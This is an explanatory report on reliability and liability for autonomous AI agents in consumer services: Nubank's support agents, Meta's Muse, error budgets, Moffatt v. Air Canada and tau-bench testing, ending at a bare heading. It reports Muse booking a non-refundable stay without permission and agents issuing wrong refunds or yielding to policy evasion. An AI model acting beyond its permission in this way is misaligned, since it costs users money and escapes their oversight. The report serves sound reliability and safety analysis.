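# Deploying autonomous AI agents safely in high-volume, error-sensitive consumer services

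## What a consumer-service agent is and where agents are in use

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is a software function that the model can call, such as one that searches an order database or pays out a refund. Banks and technology companies now run agents that answer customers, make purchases, change bookings and send email from people's accounts. Some of these companies have more than a hundred million customers, and for many requests no employee sees the agent's work before it takes effect.

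The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes the support agents at the digital bank Nubank, reserves the term for systems that follow a pattern called ReAct ("reason and act"). The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The loop runs until the model finishes the task, fails at it or needs more from the user. A workflow, by contrast, is a fixed sequence of steps that developers write in advance. Some steps may call a model, but the model does not choose the next step.

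### A card that has not arrived

One of Nubank's agents handles the question "Where is my card?", which is among the most common reasons customers contact the bank. The agent has three tools. The first retrieves the logged-in customer's profile, with address and account details. The second queries the order system for the tracking status, the expected delivery date and any confirmation of delivery. The third orders a replacement card, to the same address or a new one.

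Suppose a customer writes that a new card never came. The model reads the message, calls the first two tools and finds that the courier recorded a delivery two days ago. It compares the delivery date with the expected date and, because the address is an apartment, asks whether the concierge might have taken the envelope. The concierge doesn't have it, so the model offers a replacement. The customer accepts, and the model calls the third tool.

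The first two tools only read data. The third performs a write action, meaning a tool call that changes something in the world, such as a refund, a booking or a sent message. The distinction matters for safety because a model that misreads the tracking data gives the customer a wrong answer that they can dispute, while a model that passes the wrong address to the third tool causes a bank card to be mailed to a stranger.

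A workflow could handle the same request. A developer would define the branches (delivered or not, late or not, apartment or house), and the software would follow them. That works until a customer mentions that she moved last month and that someone stole her old card. An agent can handle this because the model chooses the next step based on what the customer has said. The drawback is that nobody can list in advance every sequence of steps the agent might take.

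In practice the two approaches mix. Nubank's agents follow ReAct closely, but the bank adds mandatory compliance checks and gives each agent a "routine", an ordered procedure that the team adapts from its human staff's manuals. When two lookups must always happen together, such as checking the courier's tracking page and the bank's own order system, the engineers combine them in a single tool written in ordinary code, so the model cannot call them in the wrong order or drop one of the results.

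The card agent's first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to an employee. It could explain how card delivery works in general, but it could not find a particular card. Later versions added the lookups and then the replacement tool. Gupta and colleagues note that the replacement tool removed the need for an employee on the most common path to a resolution.

### Agents for the company and agents for the user

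Nubank's agents work for a company and serve its customers, while another kind of agent works for a user across many companies' services. Both kinds deal with large numbers of the public, but they differ in who supplies the tools, whose rules apply and who is responsible for mistakes.

Nubank operates in Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. Its parent company, Nu Holdings (2026), reported 139 million customers for the second quarter of 2026. Exame's *Nubank bate recorde de lucro com 143 milhões de clientes* (2026) reports 143 million by the end of September, almost 120 million of them in Brazil. About 84% of customers, or roughly 120 million people, use their account in a given month. The support agents reach at most that many, since only customers with a question or a problem write to support. The bank has agents for card delivery, overdue debt, credit limits, card management and questions about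 its products. In the bank's own tests, customer satisfaction rose with all five.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres with its own browser. The user chooses which outside services to connect. The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*, published two weeks after the launch, lists Gmail, the Apple and Google calendars and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable among the options. A basic version is free, and heavier users pay US$20 or US$100 a month.

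Muse grew very quickly. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 10.9 million downloads by 20 October and 2.5 million daily active users on 16 October (Exame, *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA*, 2026). In November, a Reuters investigation still reported more than 10 million downloads and added, based on Meta's own disclosures, that around a quarter of people with Muse accounts return each day (The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*). That share is roughly consistent with Sensor Tower's estimates, since 2.5 million is 23% of 10.9 million. Neither download figure includes people who use Muse only through WhatsApp, so the number of users may be higher. The Reuters investigation also described several possible privacy failures among Meta's own staff.

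CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* names OpenAI's Dots as a rival to Muse. It also quotes Hed Kovetz, a security expert who would like the help but trusts neither product with his email or bank details. He worries that someone could exploit such an agent, or that it could go beyond its instructions.

A company that builds an agent for its own service controls both ends of each tool call. Gupta and colleagues estimate that customer-support agents typically have between 5 and 15 tools, and the company's engineers write each one and decide what it accepts. A personal agent has a browser, so it can reach nearly any website, including sites whose owners never planned for agents and may not want them. The restaurant-reservation service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts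 Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so a user can lose an account even when the agent does exactly what the user wanted. Some banks and retailers block agents altogether.

Nubank and Muse also handle responsibility differently. Nubank's agents work within the bank's existing regulated processes, with human oversight and ways for customers to contest decisions. Muse's terms of service hold the user responsible for what the agent does, according to The Straits Times. The user therefore bears the consequences of a bad booking, even though Meta controls the model and the machine it runs on.

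### What a reviewer does

Many AI systems in customer service only assist an employee. FF News, in an undated item from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, describes one at Nubank, a copilot that suggested replies to the bank's support staff and summarised earlier conversations for them. More than 45% of the staff used it. An employee can send, correct or ignore a suggested reply, so a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds. The same item mentions AI-powered chat that handled over two million chats and emails a month. When the model's reply goes straight to the customer, no employee can correct it first.

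If a share e of a model's outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches a share c of those errors, then e × (1 − c) of all outputs reach customers with an error. With invented rates of 4% for e and 75% for c, that is 1% of outputs, or 20,000 of two million messages a month. Without the reviewer, the same model would send customers 80,000 wrong messages a month.

In practice, c varies. People who see a long run of correct suggestions probably read the next one less closely, so c may well fall as the model improves. Reviewers also notice repeated errors. Employees who see the same strange suggestion several times in one morning will mention it to somebody, whereas an unreviewed agent can repeat a fault in every conversation until someone checks. Review also delays the effect of the model's output, and during that delay a mistake can be corrected without consequences. A service that removes the reviewer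 needs other ways to catch individual errors, notice repeated ones, and allow time to correct them.

Escalation, the decision to pass a case from the agent to a person, restores part of the check that employees provided. Nubank's agents transfer a conversation when it falls outside their routines, when they cannot retrieve the data they need or when the system detects low confidence in a reply. If an agent is wrong but none of these signs appears, it continues, and the employee who would have caught the mistake never sees the conversation. Nubank restricts its agents further on the most consequential decisions and does not let them make unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits.

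With Muse, the user reviews the agent's actions. Meta says that Muse prompts the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users know better than any bank employee what they wanted, but they have no training in how agents go wrong and are quite likely to be approving actions on a phone while doing something else. They also can't review an action if the prompt never appears. One Meta employee reported internally that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to the posts that Reuters reviewed.

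### How builders ran their agents in 2025

The best systematic evidence on how often agents run without a reviewer comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed the builders of 20 agents and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. It received 306 valid survey replies and kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or in a pilot.

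These agents have limited autonomy. Of the surveyed systems, 68% carry out at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% carry out fewer than five. Among the 20 interview cases, 16 follow structured workflows in which developers set the order of tasks. Many systems that their builders call agents would therefore count as workflows, or something close to them, under Nubank's definition. Only one case allows unconstrained exploration, in a sealed test environment.

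Reliability was the main difficulty. The top development priority for 38% of practitioners was "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle growth. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviews suggest that teams got unreliable systems into production by limiting the damage a failure could do. Some agents can only read data and write reports for an engineer. Others work behind a software layer that hides the live system from them, or serve only the company's own employees, who can spot mistakes and disregard them.

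Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of the deployed systems depend primarily on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check whether outputs are correct. "Primarily" seems a little strong, because respondents could select several methods: 52% also selected LLM judges (language models that score an agent's output against a written rubric) and 42% rule-based checks. The figure shows that human checking is the most widespread method, but it is weaker evidence of how much each team relies on it.

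The sample also calls for caution. The researchers found interview teams through snowball sampling, starting with their professional network. They distributed the survey through a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup, an online course and social media. All questions were optional, so the step count is based on 60 answers and the evaluation figure on 31. Even a random sample of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. The interview teams are mostly in the Americas. The researchers relied on builders' accounts of how their systems behave and did not audit the systems. They advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study also cannot show that short runs and human checks are why these agents reached deployment, because it has no matching group of agents that failed to do so.

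The study offers limited evidence about agents that serve consumers without an expert's review. About 40% of the surveyed systems serve external customers, who can include other businesses, and the interviews indicate that even these systems usually support an expert who makes the final check. Loose time limits help explain why such checks are possible. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interview cases can work in the background. There is much less time for review when a customer is waiting in a chat window.

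A limit on steps would not close that gap, because Nubank's card agent can look up the customer, look up the delivery and have a new card mailed in three tool calls, well within the ten-step limit that most of the surveyed systems observe.

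## How many errors a service can tolerate

A service that handles one million conversations a day and gets 99.9% of them right still gets 1,000 wrong each day, or 30,000 in a 30-day month. Most companies could accept that many slightly wrong delivery estimates, but no bank could accept that many payments sent to the wrong people. A company therefore has to decide how many errors of each kind it can accept, then divide each number by its volume to get the error rate it can tolerate.

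A service can tolerate fewer errors when nobody reviews the agent's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### How errors add up over steps

Most requests take an agent several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At a million such conversations a day, almost 96,000 would contain at least one failed step. To get 99.9% of ten-step conversations right, the agent must succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time.

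Failures are probably not independent, since one confusing message can mislead the model at several steps. The failures then fall in fewer conversations, so more conversations finish without any. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, the share of conversations without a failure can be anywhere from 90% to 99%, and independent failures put it near the bottom of that range. An agent may also notice a failed lookup and repeat it, but an early mistake that it does not notice can affect everything that follows. Frith Tweedie, a privacy consultant, told the NZ Herald in 2025 that models often accept earlier answers in a chain without question, so a single invented fact can carry through to the final action.

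The same article cites OpenAI's own tests, in which ChatGPT Agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that required it. If the omissions are independent, the chance that it asks every time over ten such actions is 39%. Newer agents may well do better, but even at 99%, a user who delegates ten such actions a week would have one missed confirmation about every ten weeks.

### Severity classes and error budgets

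A severity class groups errors with similar consequences. Four classes cover most of a consumer agent's errors: wrong information, a wrong action that the company can reverse, an irreversible loss, and exposure of someone's data. Each class gets an error budget, which is the number of such errors the service accepts in a period.

Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. A website with a target of 99.9% availability has a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Engineers can release new features until they use up the budget, and then they stop releasing and work on stability. A bank could similarly take away an agent's refund tool for the rest of the month once the agent has made too many irreversible mistakes.

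Suppose the bank handles 30 million conversations a month, and its staff can investigate and compensate for one irreversible error a day. The bank sets its budget for these errors at 30 a month, or one per million conversations. The table adds budgets for the other classes of error. All the numbers are invented.

| Severity class | Example | Errors accepted per month | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
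| Wrong information | Wrong delivery date | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong but reversible action | Refund of the wrong amount | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Irreversible loss | Payment to a stranger who withdraws it | 30 | 1 in 1 million |
| Exposure of data | One customer sees another's statement | 3 | 1 in 10 million |

Safety-critical industries also set stricter limits on more severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The regulator allows minor faults to occur far more often.

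An agent with a budget of 30 irreversible errors a month that averages exactly 30 would exceed the budget by chance in about 45% of months, if the errors are independent. To stay within the budget in 95% of months, it has to average about 22, or roughly 0.7 per million. Showing that an agent is that reliable takes millions of trials.

The bank also has to choose whether to measure errors per conversation or per action. If only one conversation in twenty involves an irreversible action, the 30 errors fall among 1.5 million actions, and the tolerated rate per action is one in 50,000. An engineer who sees only the rate per action may think the target is fairly loose. If new tools let the agent act in twice as many conversations, twice as many customers lose money even though the rate per action stays the same.

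Agent errors are harder to count than downtime. Monitoring software records every minute of an outage, but nobody records a wrong answer that the customer believed. If the bank discovers only one in three of its irreversible errors, ten known cases imply about thirty in total, which is enough to use up its whole budget. Staying within the budget does not make the errors lawful, since data-protection law can impose duties after a single exposure of personal data.

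### What expected loss leaves out

To compare classes, a company can calculate expected loss, which is the number of conversations times the error rate times the average cost of an error. Suppose a wrong answer costs US$2 on average, a reversible action US$15, an irreversible loss US$800 and an exposure US$5,000. With the budgets in the table, the four classes would cost US$60,000, US$45,000, US$24,000 and US$15,000 a month. The total is US$144,000, or about half a cent per conversation.

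A company can use this figure to compare an agent with the staff it would replace, or to decide when a case is worth an employee's time. But it would also lead the bank to spend the most effort on wrong answers and the least on data exposure, which is probably a mistake.

One reason is that averages from ordinary months omit rare disasters. Suppose that once in ten years a fault costs the bank US$60 million. That averages US$500,000 a month over the 120 months, more than three times the loss from everything else, but it would appear in the bank's records for only one of those months.

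Rabanser and colleagues also calculate their safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Their severity scale also seems too narrow for a bank. It counts a high-severity violation as 1 and a low-severity one as 0.25, so four minor violations weigh as much as one severe violation.

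The team tested 15 models on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which indicates that this class of error will use up its budget first. Severe violations were rare, and the most recent models broke the fewest rules. But the researchers ran only 26 usable tasks, five times per model, which is too few to show that severe violations are as rare as one in a million. They also relied on a language model to identify the violations.

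Expected loss also doesn't show which customers suffer the errors. An agent might err in 1% of conversations with one-twentieth of customers and in 0.05% of conversations with everyone else. If all customers write equally often, the overall error rate is just under 0.1%, so the service meets a 99.9% target even though one group has twenty times the error rate of the rest. That group could be people who write in an unusual way. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models perform worse when an instruction is rephrased, although a model wrote those rephrasings and real customers may write differently. The same error can also harm some customers more than others. Many people who use Nubank's agent for overdue debt have little money to spare, so a wrong charge of US$100 could mean a missed rent payment.

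### Does an agent only need to match human staff?

Some companies argue that an agent only has to do as well as the people it replaces. This argument has some merit, because employees misread accounts and misremember policies, and a company that rejects an agent with half its staff's error rate is choosing to expose its customers to more harm.

Companies can compare an agent's error rate with that of their human staff, but the human rate is usually unknown. Companies rarely publish how often their support staff give wrong answers or refund the wrong amount, and error rates from other work, such as data entry, are a poor guide to errors in conversations. A company can measure its own staff by having graders count errors by severity in a mix of human and agent conversations, without telling them which is which. The human figure should include the effect of supervisors and approval limits, since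 the agent may replace those as well.

Even if employees and a model make errors at the same rate, the errors may be spread very differently. Suppose 20,000 employees each handle 1,500 of the 30 million monthly conversations. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy can mislead at most 1,500 customers a month, while a model with the same misunderstanding can mislead every customer who asks about refunds. The model's errors are correlated, meaning they share a cause and tend to occur together.

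A million conversations a day is about 42,000 an hour. If a faulty update makes the agent send money to the wrong account in 2% of conversations, and nobody notices for six hours, the fault harms 5,000 customers. Spread over 14 years, that would average about 30 errors a month. The bank in the example could handle 30 scattered errors a month, because its staff can deal with one case a day. At that pace, 5,000 cases would take them more than 13 years.

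Human errors can be correlated too. A mistake in a staff manual misleads everyone who follows it, and Nubank adapts its agents' routines from such manuals. But some employees will notice that an instruction makes no sense and ask a colleague about it. Agents have advantages too, but only once someone has discovered the fault. One correction can fix every later conversation, whereas retraining 20,000 people takes weeks, and complete logs can help the company find everyone the fault affected.

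Matching the error rate of human staff is therefore a reasonable minimum for wrong answers and reversible mistakes. For irreversible losses and data exposure, the company also needs to limit how many customers a single fault can affect before somebody stops it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

How much a company spends on preventing errors depends partly on whether it has to pay for them. The best-known decision on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

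Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket date. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the normal price, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay.

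The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

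Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages and C$812.02 in total, including interest and fees. The award contains two small errors. Based on the tribunal's itemised prices, Moffatt paid C$1,640.36, C$10 more than the total in the decision, and the reduced fare for the first flight was C$464.23, C$10 less than the decision states. Moffatt should therefore have received C$20 more in damages. If software that calculates refunds made the same errors, it would underpay every claimant instead of just one.

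The case also shows why a company should classify errors by their consequences. The chatbot only gave wrong information, the mildest class in the table, but Moffatt bought tickets because of it and could not undo the purchase.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not submit the contract terms it relied on. The standard was reasonable care rather than perfection, so a company with thorough tests and good records might win a similar case. Moffatt had to wait 15 months after first requesting a refund to get C$812.02. Few customers would go to that trouble, so the compensation a company pays is likely to understate customers' losses from its errors.

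### When a user's agent buys the wrong thing

When an agent shops for a user, the purchase also involves the merchant and the bank that issued the card. If the cardholder disputes the purchase, the bank may return the money and recover it from the merchant, a process called a chargeback.

US law gives users limited protection when their own agent makes a poor choice. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, the law presumes that consumers who gave an agent their credentials authorised its electronic transfers, even if the agent went beyond what they intended. The rule for credit cards is arguably broad enough to cover such an agent too. Cardholders can still dispute charges for goods they did not accept or the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

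Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every preference the user selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Whether the agent exceeded its authority would depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request, and what records exist.

The card networks have only partly adapted their rules. Visa's rulebook of 24 October 2026 makes cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider as if they had made the payment themselves, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). The rulebook has no separate procedure for disputing agents' purchases, so it is unclear how card issuers will apply the clause. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants and has an interest in making the risk look large. Mastercard's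 public transaction rules do not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from a registered agent's mistakes, but has not explained what happens to the merchant.

Chargeflow found no card rule that makes the agent's developer pay, and Muse's terms hold the user responsible. The developer can therefore avoid much of the direct cost of errors that it is best able to reduce, although Goodwin expects that users may still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions. Merchants have no control over the agent, but they lose the money when a dispute succeeds, and too many chargebacks can bring penalties or end their access to card payments. This gives them a reason to block agents, as some retailers already do.

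### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), could place some of the cost on developers. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

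It is less clear which agents the directive covers. It covers cloud software, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), but not services in general, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A personal agent that people subscribe to looks like a product, but a bank's support agent is harder to classify because customers only encounter it as part of a banking service. National laws may add to the uncertainty. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

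The directive also provides compensation only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a passenger in Moffatt's position, or a customer whose money went to the wrong account, would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence. So would someone whose bank statement the agent showed to a stranger, because exposing data does not destroy or corrupt it.

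A user whose agent deleted the family photos would have a better claim. The developer could not avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later update under its control. It also could not exclude its liability by contract, even with terms that hold the user responsible for whatever the agent does.

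## Measuring reliability before launch

Once a company has decided how many errors of each kind it can accept, it needs evidence that its agent stays within those limits before customers depend on it. A useful test needs someone for the agent to talk to, a system it can change and several attempts at each task, because an agent holds conversations, changes records and may act differently when given the same request again. A list of questions with reference answers provides little evidence that the agent will stay within the limits.

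### How τ-bench works

τ-bench ("tau-bench") has all of these and is widely used to test customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built two simulated businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, a policy document and a set of tools. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and its agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The airline's agent has 13 tools, so both are within the range that Gupta and colleagues consider typical for support agents.

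A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her instructions say that if she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and that she wants to know both amounts. The return would save her US$54.04 and the exchange US$41.64, so the agent should process only the return.

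When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, but it can word its messages and order its lookups in any way. This scoring is fast and objective, but it covers only the outcome. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returns the bottle without first asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes.

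### Repeated attempts and pass^k

One attempt per task gives an average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

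C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs and k = 4, it is 15/70, or 21%. Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, and this shortcut overstates reliability on average.

Two agents that both succeed 85% of the time can have very different pass^8 scores, where pass^8 is the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed. If the first agent always fails the same 15% of tasks and always completes the rest, its pass^8 is 85%. If the second fails at random, with a 15% chance on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 is 0.85^8, or about 27%. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second agent's pass@8 is almost 100%, which makes it look better than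 the first. Pass@k makes sense for writing code, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a bank customer gets only one attempt.

If each customer asks once, both agents fail 15% of customers, so they use up an error budget equally fast. But the first agent is much easier to deploy, because the company can identify the kinds of request it fails and send those to employees, leaving the agent with work it always gets right. The company can't do this with the second agent, because its failures aren't limited to particular kinds of request.

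Most real agents fall somewhere between the two. In 2024 the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. If its failures had been purely random, that figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have had some tasks that it nearly always completed and others that it nearly always failed.

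The researchers also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong information or called a suitable tool with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item. In another 25%, it chose the wrong kind of action, usually because it misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it completed only part of a request. When the researchers removed the policy document, the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the shop but by 22 points at the airline, whose rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess. A good score in the shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent can follow a company's own rules.

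*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which steps decide the outcome by comparing the number of write actions in each run with the number in a correct run. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing write action cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, while extra or missing lookups made little difference. This is partly because only write actions can change the database that the scoring program checks. But write actions also matter more in a real service, where an unnecessary refund loses money and an unnecessary lookup adds only a fraction of a second.

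### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese in *J-tau* and also ran current models on the English version, which now includes phone support for a telecoms company's customers. The table gives the average success rate in English over three attempts per task. The last two rows show the same small model under corrected scoring and under the benchmark's own scoring.

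| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, corrected scoring | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original scoring | 93.3% | 85.3% | 98.7% |

The airline tasks have changed since 2024, so the rise from 35% to 87% reflects better tasks as well as better models. These figures are also averages, and few pass^k results have been published for the strongest current models. Small models remain very inconsistent. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B completed 33% of shop tasks on average but only 8% in all four attempts.

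### Errors in the benchmark

Under the benchmark's original scoring, the tiny model Qwen3.5-4B beats GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets of tasks, even though it often fails to reply. The benchmark treats an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault. It repeats the attempt up to three times and, if the fault persists, leaves the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline attempts with an empty reply. When Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures, its airline score fell by 64.6 points. Strong models rarely produce these errors, so their scores barely moved. A company can make the same mistake if it leaves conversations that timed out out of its own figures, since those customers got no help.

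According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a public dashboard of test results, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks also have known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. In one example from Cuadron and colleagues, the answer key requires the agent to issue a US$150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Other tasks do not specify which of a customer's credit cards to use, so the agent has to guess.

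Revisions have fixed many of these problems but not all. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were still invalid because they either couldn't be solved or had more than one reasonable answer. This matters most for the strongest models, because once an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, most of its remaining failures may come from errors in the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95% of the 41 airline tasks that the researchers left unchanged, but only 28% of six that they later repaired. Those six tasks account for about two-thirds of its failures on the 47.

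Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) tested the automatic checks in τ²-bench, a successor in which the customer can also use tools, by giving them slightly wrong outcomes. The checks accepted at least one such outcome on 33 tasks, and on average they caught only 53% of the wrong outcomes. On some other tasks, they could not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds upset customers and covers ten kinds of business, including banking. Human reviewers checked all 580 of its tasks before release and found that 101 needed correction.

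A company that builds a test from its own policies will probably make errors in it at a similar rate. An employee should review every task that a strong model always fails, because the task itself is often wrong. The employee should also review a sample of passes, because a check that is too lenient will pass incorrect work and leave no failure to investigate.

### The Princeton reliability study

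Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, whose safety score appears in the discussion of expected loss, argue that average success leaves out most of what an operator needs to know. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as separate parts of reliability. They tested 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Each model attempted each task five times.

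Consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, as do five failures, while three out of five give 0.04. Of the two agents with 85% success, the one that fails the same tasks every time scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores 0.49 over many attempts. With only five attempts per task, the second agent's expected score is higher, at about 0.59, because it will often succeed five times in a row by luck.

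The score deliberately excludes accuracy. On the dashboard for the original 50 airline tasks, the least accurate of 13 agents completes 21% of tasks but has the highest outcome consistency, because it fails so consistently. The full consistency measure also covers the agent's sequence of actions and its use of computing resources. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but vary the order. The order can matter in a bank, where an agent may have to verify a customer's identity before it opens the account.

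To measure robustness, the researchers changed the test conditions and divided the new success rate by the original one, capping the score at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. In one test, they made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, through connection, login or tool-call errors. In others, they changed the format of the data that tools return, or reworded the customer's request without changing its meaning.

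Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording requests caused more trouble. On the dashboard for the original tasks, 12 of the 13 agents score at least 0.95 with injected faults, but only two do with reworded requests. Customers phrase the same request in thousands of ways, so this weakness would affect a live service every day. The good results with faults probably don't extend to a long outage, because an agent can often get past a random fault by retrying.

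Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. To score calibration, the researchers grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 1. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time and always reports 85% confidence gets a perfect calibration score, but its reports are useless for deciding which cases an employee should check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Their main predictability measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average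 of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Having an agent ask for help when its confidence is low therefore looks more promising for narrow support tasks than for open-ended ones, because it depends on discrimination. The researchers asked for confidence only after the task was over, when a real service would already have issued any refund.

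The safety score covers four kinds of violation on τ-bench: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get around a policy. Wrong amounts are the most common, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from earlier τ-bench runs. One agent refunded US$200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed US$100. Another charged US$2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was US$1,000.

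### Did reliability improve?

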